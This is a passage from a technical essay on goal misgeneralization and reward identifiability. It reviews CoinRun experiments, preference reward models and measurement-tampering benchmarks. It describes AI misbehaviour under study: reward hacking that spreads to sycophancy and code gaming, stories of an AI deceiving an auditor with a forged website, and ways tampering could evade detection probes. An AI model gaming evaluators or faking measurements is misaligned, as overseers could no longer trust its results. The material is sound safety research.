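In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level full of obstacles and enemies. Touching the coin earns a reward and completes the level. Let the outcome $y$ be 1 if the agent gets the coin, and let the measurement $m$ be 1 if it reaches the far end of the level. When the coin is always at the far end, $y$ and $m$ are always equal. When the coin can be elsewhere, an agent can get it without reaching the end, or run past it to the end and earn nothing.

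The agent is always rewarded for reaching the coin, so the labels are correct throughout, but the states it can visit in training vary. The comparison with the vault is imperfect because nobody designed the end of the level to measure anything and the agent cannot tamper with it.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on different shares of levels with a randomly placed coin. They tested every agent on levels with randomly placed coins and counted how often it reached the end without getting the coin. They counted agents that died or got stuck separately, because that is a failure of skill. Agents that had never seen a randomly placed coin in training generally ignored the coin. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made this failure much rarer, and higher shares reduced it further.

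Their agents normally trained on 100,000 levels, so 2% is about 2,000 levels, far more than a statistician would need to tell the two goals apart. But running to the end loses the reward in fewer than 2% of levels, because an agent that ignores the coin often hits it by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a crude policy of running and jumping to the right got 55.5% of randomly placed coins. If that also held in the 2022 experiment, an agent that ignored the coin lost its reward in fewer than 1% of the training levels. The bias towards running right must have been fairly weak if such a small loss could largely overcome it.

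### How varied the discrepant cases are

The 2% figure need not carry over to other tasks. In another game that Langosco and colleagues tried, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. If the cheese is always in the top right corner during training, the mouse learns to go to the corner. They let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and increased its size in steps from 1 to 16. The mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but to their surprise it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

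A likely explanation is that a larger region makes discrepant cases common but keeps them all close to the corner. A mouse that heads for the corner and then looks around for cheese would do well on every training maze. A similar strategy would not work with randomly placed coins, which are rare but can be anywhere in the level.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the same kind of change in CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization* and got a more encouraging result. For each training run, they chose a starting point and placed coins between it and the end of the level, at intervals of 10% of the level's length. Agents trained with coins in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it. The results are averages over ten training runs with different random seeds.

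This setting has many more discrepant cases than the 2% setting. If the coin is equally likely to be 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along, it is short of the end in two thirds of the levels. So in CoinRun, a narrow range of coin positions was enough when discrepant cases were common, and a low share of discrepant cases was enough when the range was wide. Neither team tested discrepant cases that were both rare and all alike, which is probably what most real training sets contain.

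Shah and colleagues also built a game in which correct labels on the relevant cases were not enough to teach an agent the intended behavior. The agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it, and it can pick up shields, which destroy monsters. A good player collects shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone. In 25-step episodes, some monsters are nearly always left, so an agent that always prefers shields does well. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on these episodes and tested it on 200-step episodes. It kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and it got fewer apples than an agent trained on the longer episodes.

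They point out that the short episodes contained enough information to tell the goals apart, because the agent sometimes got a point for eating an apple but never got one for a shield. When they lengthened the training episodes to 100 steps, which gave the agent some time without monsters, it behaved almost exactly like an agent trained on 200-step episodes.

Later work has tried to make discrepant levels common without anyone having to find them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, whose theory the previous section described, also reports experiments in small grid worlds. Agents trained on levels drawn from a fixed distribution learned the wrong goal. Existing methods in which an adversary picks the levels were more robust. These methods still failed sometimes, though the more advanced versions failed less often.

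### What agents learn when no case is discrepant

Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level seem to have pursued the coin itself very little, if at all. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, their agent's reward hardly changed, so it must have been touching visible coins by accident too. Armstrong and colleagues' standard agent got 59.1% of randomly placed coins, against 55.5% for the crude policy. They think the difference may come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues, however, found that their agent missed the coin less often than it would have missed an invisible one.

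Different parts of these agents learned different wrong goals. Langosco and colleagues' agent has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which predicts future reward. The critic's predictions were highest at the end of the level, with no discernible difference between levels with and without a coin there. The critic valued the spot just before the end wall most, but when the experimenters let the agent pass through that wall, it did so all 114 times it reached it.

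The critic had learned to value the wall, and the actor had learned to move right. Reaching the wall, moving right and getting the coin all fit the training levels, so the identified set contains at least three goals. A test that ruled out the wall as the agent's goal would not have shown that its goal was the coin.

In a second maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line and then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape predicted the reward equally well in the training mazes, so the preference for colour must have come from the network and its training method.

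### New levels without rewards

Armstrong and colleagues asked whether discrepant cases help if nobody labels them. They trained an agent on levels with the coin at the end, then let it explore 50 levels with random coins, where it received no reward. From the images it recorded, their algorithm produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. They used these in two ways, and tested the resulting agents on 50,000 levels:

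| Agent | Share of random coins collected |
|---|---|
| Crude policy of moving right | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| Agent that maximises the average of the two candidates | 65.4% |
| Agent for which a person chose between the candidates | 71.7% |

The third agent does better than the standard one without knowing which candidate is right, because it pursues both. The fourth agent relies on a person who looks at two images, each typical of what one candidate scores highly, and picks the one that shows success. That choice labels a discrepant case, so the result is consistent with the non-identifiability proof. One label was enough because the algorithm had already reduced the possible goals to two, one of which happened to be correct.

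This experiment gives little evidence of how often an algorithm can do that. The algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers cannot easily check it, and Armstrong and colleagues report results for only one game. The best agent missed 28% of the coins, although the paper's subtitle is "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation". Some of those misses may be failures of skill rather than the result of a wrong goal, but the scores do not separate the two.

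An earlier method with a published algorithm works in a similar way on images and text. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) removed every discrepant case from the labelled data in several standard datasets, so that, for example, all the remaining waterbirds were photographed over water. Their method trains several classifiers that fit the labels but whose predictions on new, unlabelled data are as unrelated to each other as possible. A little extra information can then select one of them. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) calls the share of cases on which the true rule and a false one agree the "spurious ratio", which is $1-\varepsilon$ here. The method can work when this ratio is 1 in the labelled data, but only if the unlabelled data contain discrepant cases on which the classifiers can disagree.

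### Preference data with correlated features

The experiments on language-model preferences by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary overlap between features of a text instead of positions in a game. They used a collection of responses to prompts, each with scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as

$$r=\tfrac14\,(\text{truthfulness})+\tfrac34\,(\text{instruction-following})$$

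and labelled the response with the higher reward as the preferred one. A reward model (a network trained to predict such preferences) then saw the texts and labels but not the scores. This is close to the earlier regression on $y$ and $m$, except that the right answer is a mixture and the model has to work out both features from the text.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built four training sets of 15,000 comparisons each. Across the sets, the correlation between the two responses' difference in truthfulness score and their difference in instruction-following score ranged from 0 to 0.9. They tested each model on new comparisons with the same correlation as its training set, and on comparisons in which one response was more truthful and the other followed the instructions better (a correlation of −0.8).

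| Correlation in training | Training pairs in which the features conflict (approx.) | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, features in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

(The second column comes from their formula for normally distributed scores, $\tfrac12-\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. The real scores are only roughly like that.)

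The strongest correlation lowers the model's accuracy by less than 2 points on familiar data, so a developer who tested only on such data would hardly notice a problem. It lowers accuracy by nearly 7 points on conflicting pairs. These pairs are also harder in themselves, since even the model in the first row, trained with no correlation, does about 5 points worse on them. So only about half of the almost 10-point gap in the last row is due to the correlation. The correlation in the full collection of responses is 0.63, so a model trained on a random sample of them would probably do about as badly as the one in the third row.

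Conflicting cases in 14% of pairs were too few here, although random coins in only 2% of levels helped a lot in CoinRun. This may be because an agent can see a coin directly and replay similar levels for millions of steps, whereas the reward model has to infer two abstract qualities from 15,000 pairs of texts.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that none of the four training sets strictly violates positivity, so they describe the loss of accuracy as a statistical problem caused by weak overlap, not a failure of identifiability. They are right, but the training sets were all the same size, so the experiment does not show how much more data would be needed to recover the lost accuracy. If the training method also favours one of the features, more data with the same correlation might never recover it fully.

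### Helpful and harmless replies

Their second study includes a case with no overlap. It uses a well-known dataset in which some labellers judged which of two replies was more helpful, and others judged which was less harmful. The labellers judging helpfulness mostly saw ordinary requests for assistance, while those judging harmlessness saw different prompts, which tried to get the model to misbehave. A reward model's training data therefore don't include, for example, labellers' choices of the more helpful reply to a harmful request.

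Positivity here concerns combinations of a labeller's objective and a type of prompt. Other researchers had already added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could choose how many of these mismatched cases to include. They made six training sets of 30,000 comparisons and trained three kinds of model on each. The basic model received the objective as an additional input. The second had a shared core and a separate output, or head, for each objective. The third added an adversary to the second design. This was a small network trained to predict the objective from the core's internal representation. They trained the core to make this prediction difficult, with the aim of stopping the core from relying on the type of prompt.

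The accuracies on mismatched test cases were:

| Mismatched share of training cases | Basic model | Separate heads | Separate heads and adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 40% | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% |
| 30% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 20% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 10% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 0% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

Without any mismatched cases, all three models do only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, though they are 64% to 68% accurate on matched cases. The bottom row is the only one in which the more elaborate designs do worse than the basic one, so they did not make up for the missing combinations.

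The third model did make better use of a small share of mismatched cases. Replacing 10% of the training set with them raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, but raised the basic model's by only 1.0. Replacing another 40% raised the third model's accuracy by a further 4.8 points.

These accuracies are low even with full overlap, and the mismatched labels are synthetic, so differences of about a percentage point mean little. The models were also given each labeller's objective. In ordinary preference data the objective is usually unknown, and a developer could not even count the mismatched cases.

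### A vault in Python

The four datasets in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) are the closest experimental counterpart to the SmartVault, and one of them is based on it. Each case in that dataset is a short Python program. A list called the vault starts out containing a diamond object, and then a "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code that may remove the diamond, add decoys or change how the vault works. Three measurements follow: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault. In one fake, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock after the protector has rewritten the functions that report the shine and print the contents.

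The programs fall into a trusted set, built from 29 simple templates that never cause tampering, and an untrusted set that also uses 76 harder ones:

| Cases | Number | Diamond in the vault? | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted, positive | 2,500 | Yes | All positive |
| Trusted, negative | 2,500 | No | All negative |
| Untrusted, real positives | 8,000 | Yes | All positive |
| Untrusted, fake positives | 2,000 | No | All positive |
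| Untrusted, negative | 7,000 | Almost always no | All negative |
| Untrusted, mixed | 3,000 | Almost always no | Some positive, some negative |

If $m$ is defined as 1 when all three measurements are positive, the discrepancy rate is about 8%, and nearly all the discrepant cases are fakes. A detection method may use outcomes only from the trusted set, where they always match the measurements. For the untrusted set, it gets only the measurements. The earlier example of inspectors who check the vault only by day has the same arrangement.

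Roger and colleagues give two reasons for keeping fakes out of the trusted set. First, somebody would have to label the fakes using a further measurement, such as human judgement, and the researchers want methods that work even when that measurement can be fooled. Second, people may find it too hard to build a convincing fake that they still understand well enough to label.

Since the outcome and the combined measurement fit all the available labels equally well, no method can tell them apart without an extra assumption. Roger and colleagues first train a language model to predict the measurements from the code. Most of their methods then train a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The main ones differ in what they assume:

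- Probing for evidence of tampering trains the probe to separate mixed cases from trusted ones. Measurements that contradict each other reveal that something is wrong without anybody checking the vault. The method assumes that successful tampering looks like tampering that partly failed.
- Dirtiness probing separates trusted positives from untrusted ones, real and fake together. It assumes that the fakes look stranger.
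- Probing after concept erasure removes the direction in the activations that separates positive from negative measurements, then trains on the trusted set. It assumes that what remains will track the diamond.
- Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the whole model and leaves out the combined measurement for untrusted positives, in the hope that the model will fall back on its own knowledge of the diamond.

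### Scores above and below chance

The score for each method is the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake, so guessing gives 0.5. On the vault dataset, with a 350-million-parameter model, Roger and colleagues report 0.93 for the evidence probe, 0.91 for the dirtiness probe and 0.89 for exclusion fine-tuning. All four methods beat the simple baselines, such as training on the trusted set alone. In the results section, Roger and colleagues report a clear gap between these methods and a probe trained on the true outcomes, but in the summary table they describe four methods as close to matching that probe.

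They also varied the proportions of fake and real positives. The evidence and dirtiness probes stayed accurate over the whole range, but concept erasure outperformed them when fakes were common relative to real positives. The discrepant cases in these experiments were unlabelled, whereas CoinRun's randomly placed coins came with correct rewards. The methods worked about as well on kinds of tampering absent from the training programs.

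The second dataset contains 3,825 training stories and 675 validation stories. The language model GPT-4 wrote them about an AI that has to earn a certain profit. In some stories, the AI deceives the auditor instead, for example with a forged bank website. GPT-4 also makes the measurements by predicting what the auditor would find on the bank's website, in a call to the bank and in the transaction records. Of the stories, 11% are trusted, 16% are real positives and 13% are fakes.

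On the stories, some probes trained on the trusted set scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fakes above real successes. Roger and colleagues infer that some feature distinguishing fakes from real successes works in the opposite direction to what a classifier naturally learns from the trusted stories. A developer with a few labelled fakes could reverse such a probe's ranking, but without them could not tell that it was backwards.

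The evidence probe did best on the stories but was far from perfect. It failed on a variant of the dataset in which each text stated whether the auditor's findings would be inconsistent or show signs of tampering. The probe had probably learned to predict whether the auditor would find evidence, which is another measurement, instead of whether there was any tampering.

Results on the other two datasets were worse. On one, where the task is to judge whether a text meets a certain condition, the evidence probe beat the simple baselines but fell well short of a probe trained on the true answers. On the other, where the task is to judge whether a program that passes its tests is correct, no method beat the simplest baselines. Neither dataset contains cases where failed tampering leaves strong evidence behind, which might explain the worse results, though Roger and colleagues are not sure.

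All four datasets are fixed collections of examples, so nothing in them was optimised to escape detection. An AI trained to produce good measurements would have reason to avoid the failed tampering attempts that the evidence probe learns from, and might leave many cases where every sensor is fooled and very few mixed cases. Roger and colleagues suggest having people stage partial tampering, which should be easier than fooling every sensor at once, or training a copy of the AI to tamper in a safer environment.

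## What one kind of discrepancy reveals about another

A training set may contain many discrepant cases of one kind and none of another. For example, the vault's owners can hang a photograph in front of their own camera, but they can't stage a fake so good that they wouldn't recognise it. Training cases with a photograph over the lens rule out some goals without further assumptions. Whether they also reveal the value of a perfect fake depends on which features of a state determine its value, and the training data can only partly settle that.

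### Ruling out goals one at a time

Suppose the vault has a camera, a weight sensor under the pedestal and a human inspector, whose verdict becomes the label. Let $c$, $w$ and $h$ be 1 if the camera, sensor and inspector, respectively, indicate a diamond, and 0 otherwise. In ordinary cases all three agree with the outcome $y$. The outcome goal $U=y$ fits the labels, and so does $U=h$, the goal of having the inspector report a diamond. Among the utility functions that take only the values 0 and 1 and depend only on the two instruments, four fit: $c$, $w$, $cw$ (both must indicate a diamond) and $\max(c,w)$ (either is enough).

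Each row below adds one kind of case to the rows above it:

| Cases added | $c$ | $w$ | $h$ (label) | $y$ | Instrument goals that still fit | Other goals that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases only | – | – | – | – | $c$, $w$, $cw$, $\max(c,w)$ | $y$, $h$ |
| A photograph over the lens hides an empty pedestal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $w$, $cw$ | $y$, $h$ |
| A stone of the right weight replaces the diamond | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $cw$ | $y$, $h$ |
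| A glass copy of the right weight, which the inspector recognises | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | None | $y$, $h$ |
| A perfect copy, which fools the inspector | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | None | $h$ |

The glass copy rules out every goal based on the two instruments, because it produces the same readings as a real diamond but gets a different label. The photograph and the stone together don't rule out all such goals, because a system with the goal $cw$ gets both right and would still accept a glass copy.

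The perfect copy rules out the outcome goal, as happens whenever labels follow a measurement. No case that the inspector labels can rule out $U=h$, since $h$ is the label, so somebody else has to catch the inspector in an error. If a gemmologist tests the perfect copies in a laboratory and changes their labels to 0, the outcome goal fits again and $U=h$ does not. But the goal of having the gemmologist report a diamond now fits as well, until a copy fools the gemmologist and somebody else discovers the error. The more general goal of having a 1 in the final record still fits after every correction, because each correction changes the record.

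The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds a similar persistence in trained models. It concludes that reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in ways its designers did not intend, can continue when the particular exploit changes. It describes models that increasingly follow "whatever signal the evaluator makes easiest to optimize". A goal defined in terms of the evaluator would produce this pattern, because closing one loophole leaves the goal intact. A collection of separate tricks that draw on the same skills might also produce it.

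*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) measures how far one kind of hacking carries over to another. Training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%, although sycophancy earned it no reward. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Detectors carried over between sycophancy and padded answers, but much less between either of these and code gaming. A detector trained on either sycophancy or padded answers and tested on the other scored 0.75 to 0.77, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. When code gaming was one of the two, the score was only 0.55 to 0.62.

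### Value that depends on a few features

To predict the labels of cases that the data lack, we need an assumption that links them to cases the data contain. For language-model preferences, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state the assumption in terms of features. An item $t$ is a prompt with two replies, and $L(t)$ is 1 if a labeller shown that item would pick the first reply. Let $f(t)$ list the relevant features of the prompt and of both replies, such as the topic and how truthful each reply is. Two conditions then replace positivity for whole texts:

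- *Latent sufficiency*: the rewards of the replies depend on the texts only through their features.
- *Latent positivity*: every combination of feature values occurs with positive probability.

Let $Z$ be the features of a randomly drawn item and let $z=f(t)$. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
E[L(t)] &= E[L(z)] && (1)\\
&= E[L(z)\mid Z=z] && (2)\\
&= E[L\mid Z=z], && (3)
\end{aligned}
$$

where $L(z)$ is the pick for an item with features $z$. Line (1) follows from latent sufficiency, given that a labeller's random errors do not depend on the item. Lines (2) and (3) follow as in the adjustment formula, with latent positivity in place of positivity. The item $t$ need never appear in the data, because other items with the same features can take its place.

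Suppose value in the vault depends only on $y$ and $m$. A photograph over the lens and a doctored recording both have $y=0$ and $m=1$, so labels on photographs also determine the value of doctored recordings. But if the inspector's verdict $h$ is a third feature, a glass copy and a perfect copy differ in $h$, and even thousands of labels on glass copies don't determine the value of a perfect copy. Whether two discrepancies count as the same kind therefore depends on which features are listed.

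A short list of features makes latent positivity easier to satisfy but latent sufficiency less plausible. Two yes-or-no features have four combinations, while twenty have more than a million. Some combinations are also rare for good reasons. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the examples of an informal reply to a professional question and a reply that is both complete and succinct. The designer can't always simplify the problem by treating each feature separately, since the best length for a summary differs from that for a story.

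The latent positivity condition can be weaker than stated. Under the Bradley–Terry model, for instance, labellers don't have to compare a blocked lens with a fake diamond. If they compare each with a real, visible diamond, those two differences in value determine the third.

### Additive values and several environments

A stronger assumption is that features contribute to value additively, as in the linear reward $r=\beta_y\,y+\beta_m\,m$. Ordinary cases show that $\beta_y+\beta_m=1$, so the value of one kind of discrepancy fully determines the value of the other. Suppose the owners also add blocked lenses, which are harmless and easy to stage, but no fakes. A blocked lens is worth $\beta_y$, so if the owners label it 1, then $\beta_m$, the value of a fake, must be 0.

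However, the same calculation can go badly wrong. Owners who want a diamond that is both real and visible, with $U=y\,m$, label a blocked lens 0. The linear model then fits every training case perfectly with $\beta_y=0$ and $\beta_m=1$, but it values a fake at 1 even though the diamond has been stolen and the owners would value the fake at 0.

Additive rewards also make it possible to combine environments. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies how a teacher who knows the true reward should choose environments and feedback for a learner. It proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave an ambiguity that a second environment removes.

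Let $\beta$ be the vector of true coefficients. Feedback ranks the trajectories that are possible in an environment, so it depends on $\beta$ only through products $\beta\cdot\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between two trajectories' feature totals. Suppose some direction $u$ is at right angles to every such difference in the first environment. Then

$$(\beta+a\,u)\cdot\Delta=\beta\cdot\Delta$$

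for any number $a$, and no feedback from that environment can distinguish $\beta$ from $\beta+a\,u$. If the second environment offers a difference $\Delta'$ with $u\cdot\Delta'<0$, a large enough $a$ makes $(\beta+a\,u)\cdot\Delta'$ negative although $\beta\cdot\Delta'$ is not. The altered reward then ranks two trajectories in the wrong order, and feedback from the second environment rules it out.

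In a vault building where nobody can block the lens or plant a fake, the diamond and the picture are always present or absent together. Every $\Delta$ is therefore a multiple of $(1,1)$, and $u=(-1,1)$ moves value from the diamond to the picture without changing any ranking. In a second building, people can block the lens. Comparing a visible diamond with a hidden one gives $\Delta'=(0,1)$, and if the owners are indifferent between the two, then $\beta_m=0$. Pooled data must always include discrepant cases from at least one building, but these need not be fakes.

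Larian and colleagues tested a teacher that first picks the environments that add the most new constraints and then picks feedback within them. In two kinds of grid world, with 50 random layouts of each, the learned rewards led to zero or nearly zero regret on layouts held back from teaching. The same number of queries drawn at random gave worse results. In one kind of grid world, touching lava carried by far the largest penalty, but random pairs of trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it, so most comparisons gave no information about that penalty. Emergency stops were more informative because they tended to come just before the agent entered the lava. The teacher had access to the true reward and made no mistakes, and the learner had the complete list of features. If a feature is missing from the list, adding environments may not be enough.

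### Coverage from other agents

Observations of other agents can also fill a gap, provided that the agents are similar enough. Suppose two agents each have a chance to cover a camera in two rooms, and we never see agent B in the second room. The entries are the log-odds of choosing honest work:

| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 2 | 1 |
| Agent B | 4 | no data |

If both agents follow a single shared pattern, each to its own degree, the rows are proportional and the missing entry must be 2. Without that assumption, the missing entry could have any value.

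*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to many agents who share an environment but have different rewards. It assumes that the table of log-odds has low rank, so every row is a mixture of a few shared patterns. A researcher who knows how the environment works and fixes an average reward for each state by convention can then calculate the rewards from the log-odds.

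To measure whether the data are sufficient, they define a coverage coefficient:

$$c_0=\min_{\Delta\neq 0}\frac{\sum_{i,s}d_{i,s}\,\lVert\Delta_{i,s}\rVert^2}{\sum_{i,s}\lVert\Delta_{i,s}\rVert^2}.$$

Here $d_{i,s}$ is the probability that an observation shows agent $i$ in state $s$, and $\Delta_{i,s}$ is the error in that agent's estimated log-odds there. If errors of every form were possible, the worst one would be confined to the rarest cell, and $c_0$ would equal the smallest $d_{i,s}$. It would then be positive only if no cell were empty, which is the ordinary positivity condition. Tran and colleagues take the minimum only over errors compatible with low rank, so $c_0$ is positive if every such error affects at least one cell with data.

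The example has two agents and two states. Observations fall in three of the four cells with probabilities ¼, ¼ and ½, and never in the fourth. The table has rank one, and $c_0$ is at least 1/76. The rewards in the empty cell are therefore identifiable, but learning them may take a lot of data. The error bound is inversely proportional to $c_0$, so if $c_0$ were half as large, the same bound would require about four times as many observations.

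Low rank cannot make up for every gap. The agents who visit a state must between them display all the shared patterns, or $c_0$ is zero, so it is zero if any state has no visitors. For example, if no agent has ever had the chance to doctor a recording, watching more agents in other situations does not help.

Tran and colleagues tested whether the patterns matter as well as the number of visits. In certain states, they deleted observations of the agents who contributed most to one pattern. In control states, they deleted the same number of observations without targeting any pattern. The more they deleted, the larger the additional error became, mostly in the targeted pattern. In a simulated recommender system, they then changed the environment so that users reached states where the data contained no observations of them. For every 10 percentage points of extra time in such states, two existing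 methods lost about 17 points of performance, while the low-rank method showed no clear decline. However, the simulated users all cared about the same four features, which made the low-rank assumption unusually safe.

### Relationships that stay the same

A learner can also use differences between environments to choose between features, by discarding correlations that hold in some environments but not in others. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) calls a set of features invariant if the distribution of the label given those features is the same in every environment. A related method, invariant risk minimisation, looks for a representation of the inputs for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) explains that this method is designed to drop every correlation specific to an environment, whereas a model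 fitted by maximum likelihood reproduces the statistics of its training data.

Suppose the owners of two vaults open them before labelling. When the camera shows a diamond, it is fake in 1% of cases at the first vault and 10% at the second. A real diamond always gets the label 1 at both vaults, so the relation between outcome and label is invariant. The relation between measurement and label is not, because a diamond on camera gets the label 1 in 99% of cases at the first vault and 90% at the second.

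Invariance selects the wrong feature if the labels come from an inspector whose error rate varies between sites. Suppose the inspector passes 2% of empty vaults at the first site and 20% at the second. The relationship between the outcome $y$ and the label then differs between the sites, but the inspector's verdict $h$ always matches the label at both. A search for invariant features would therefore discard $y$ and keep $h$.

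Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, prove when invariance is enough to recover the features that matter. They divide a text's features into a relevant factor, which determines the reward, and a spurious factor, which does not, and assume that environments differ only in the spurious factor. They need three further conditions:

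1. Any event that depends on the spurious factor has different probabilities in at least two environments.
2. The learned representation has the same distribution in every environment.
3. The relevant factor contains everything needed to predict the reward and nothing superfluous, and the learned representation is also enough to predict it.

The proof is by contradiction. If the representation depended on the spurious factor, some event defined by the representation would have different probabilities in two environments, which contradicts the second condition. So the representation is a function of the relevant factor alone. If this function merged two values of the relevant factor, the merged version would still predict the reward, so the relevant factor would have contained something superfluous. The representation therefore equals the relevant factor up to a relabelling of its values.

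The first condition fails if $\varepsilon=0$ at every site, because $m$ then equals $y$, and $y$ has the same distribution everywhere by assumption. Even when $\varepsilon$ is not zero everywhere, the condition is very demanding. For a continuous spurious factor such as image brightness, a theorem of Lyapunov implies that with any finite number of environments, some set of brightness values has probability one half in all of them. The assumption that environments differ only in the spurious factor is also doubtful for vaults. If thieves are more active at one site, the outcome varies between sites, and a representation that tracked it would violate the second condition.

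Yang and colleagues' method does not use several environments, which they leave to future work. It splits a reward model's internal representation into two parts, predicts the reward from one, and trains the other to contain no information about the reward. They tested it by adding a stock opening phrase to 80% of preferred replies and 20% of rejected ones. When the phrase was equally common on both in the test set, a standard reward model's accuracy on familiar kinds of prompt was 11.4 points lower than after training on unaltered data. Theirs was 1.7 points lower. But if the phrase was added to each reply independently, it was on the rejected reply in about one in 17 of the training pairs where only one reply had it. The experiment therefore shows that the method copes well with weak overlap, but does not show how it would do with no overlap.

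### Which assumptions can be checked

We cannot test latent sufficiency on kinds of cases that are missing from the training distribution. Let $U$ depend only on $y$ and $m$, and let $V$ equal $U + 1$ on doctored recordings and $U$ everywhere else. Latent sufficiency holds for $U$ but not for $V$. If the training distribution contains no doctored recordings, $U$ and $V$ agree on its whole support, so they are observationally equivalent by the earlier proof.

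A further difficulty is that a model usually has to learn the feature list. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that it may pick up spurious features, such as length or formatting, and that leaving out a relevant feature biases the result. In the vault, if $y=m$ throughout training, a network can represent both with a single "diamond" feature and lose no accuracy. Penalties on superfluous information, which Yang and colleagues use, would encourage this merging. Merging the two also hides the lack of overlap. Latent positivity appears to hold because the single feature takes both of its values in training, even though two of the four combinations of $y$ and $m$ never occur.

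Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking labellers for their reasons as well as their choices. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) explores this with simulated robots that must handle the larger or the smaller of two cubes. The cubes differ in colour as well as size, so a preference between two trajectories may reflect either feature. A labeller who mentions size resolves the ambiguity even if size and colour always go together. This works only for features that the labeller thinks to mention.

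All learning relies on assumptions of this sort. No two glass copies are identical, so even predicting the label of the next one assumes that a new scratch makes no difference. Such assumptions often hold. For example, CoinRun agents that had seen coins only in the last fifth of a level learned to collect them anywhere. An untested assumption is therefore not in itself a reason to reject an extrapolation. But the assumptions in this section differ in how much evidence anyone can gather for them.

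Designers can partly test latent sufficiency by leaving one kind of discrepancy out of training and testing on it. For example, they can train on photographs and stones and test on glass copies. A system with the goal $cw$ would fail, which would show that the three do not belong together. The detector scores for sycophancy, padding and code gaming are results of this type. Success is weaker evidence than failure because it covers only the kinds of discrepancy that people thought of and managed to stage.

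Additivity can be tested wherever features occur both separately and together, but owners with blocked lenses and no fakes can't test it. Tran and colleagues varied the number of patterns in the low-rank assumption and found that the recovered rewards got gradually worse with too few, so a designer can look for the point where adding patterns stops helping. The coverage coefficient is harder to check because it depends on the true log-odds, including those in the empty cells. Testing at a new site can show that a claim of invariance is false, but not that invariance will hold at the next site.

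Researchers can test a learned representation by changing the outcome and nothing else. Yang and colleagues replaced the final answers in correct mathematical solutions with wrong ones. Their model lowered its reward in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for a standard reward model. They could run this test because they knew the right answers. If the vault's inspector supplies the labels for such tests as well as for training, a system with the goal $U=h$ passes all of them.

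## Bounds and cautious choice where overlap is missing

Designers who accept none of the extrapolating assumptions above learn nothing from their labels about the value of the kinds of cases missing from the data. They can still work out how much those unknown values could affect a decision, and prefer policies that depend little on them. A state is covered if it lies in the support of the labelled data, and uncovered otherwise.

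### Bounds on a policy's value

Let a policy end in an uncovered state with probability $p$, let $S$ be what it earns from covered states, and let $u$ be the average utility of the uncovered states it enters. Its value is

$$V=S+p\,u.$$

The labels determine $S$ but not $u$. If utility always lies between 0 and 1, then $S\le V\le S+p$, so the value is known only to within $p$. Here are two policies for running the vault:

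| Policy | $p$ | $S$ | Lowest value | Midpoint | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

B has the higher midpoint, but A has the better worst case. B is certainly better if its uncovered states are worth more than 0.47 on average, and certainly worse if they are worth less than 0.40. Choosing by midpoint also extrapolates, because it assumes that uncovered states are worth ½ on average.

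These intervals can't be narrowed without further assumptions, even with more data of the same kind. If the uncovered states are all fakes, both policies have their lowest values under the outcome goal and their highest under the measurement goal, and both goals are in the identified set.

They do depend on the range of utility. If losing the diamond could be as bad as −10, the lowest values become 0.60 for A and −2.32 for B, and the midpoints now favour A too. The designers also need to know $p$, which means knowing where each policy leads.

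### What a smoothness assumption adds

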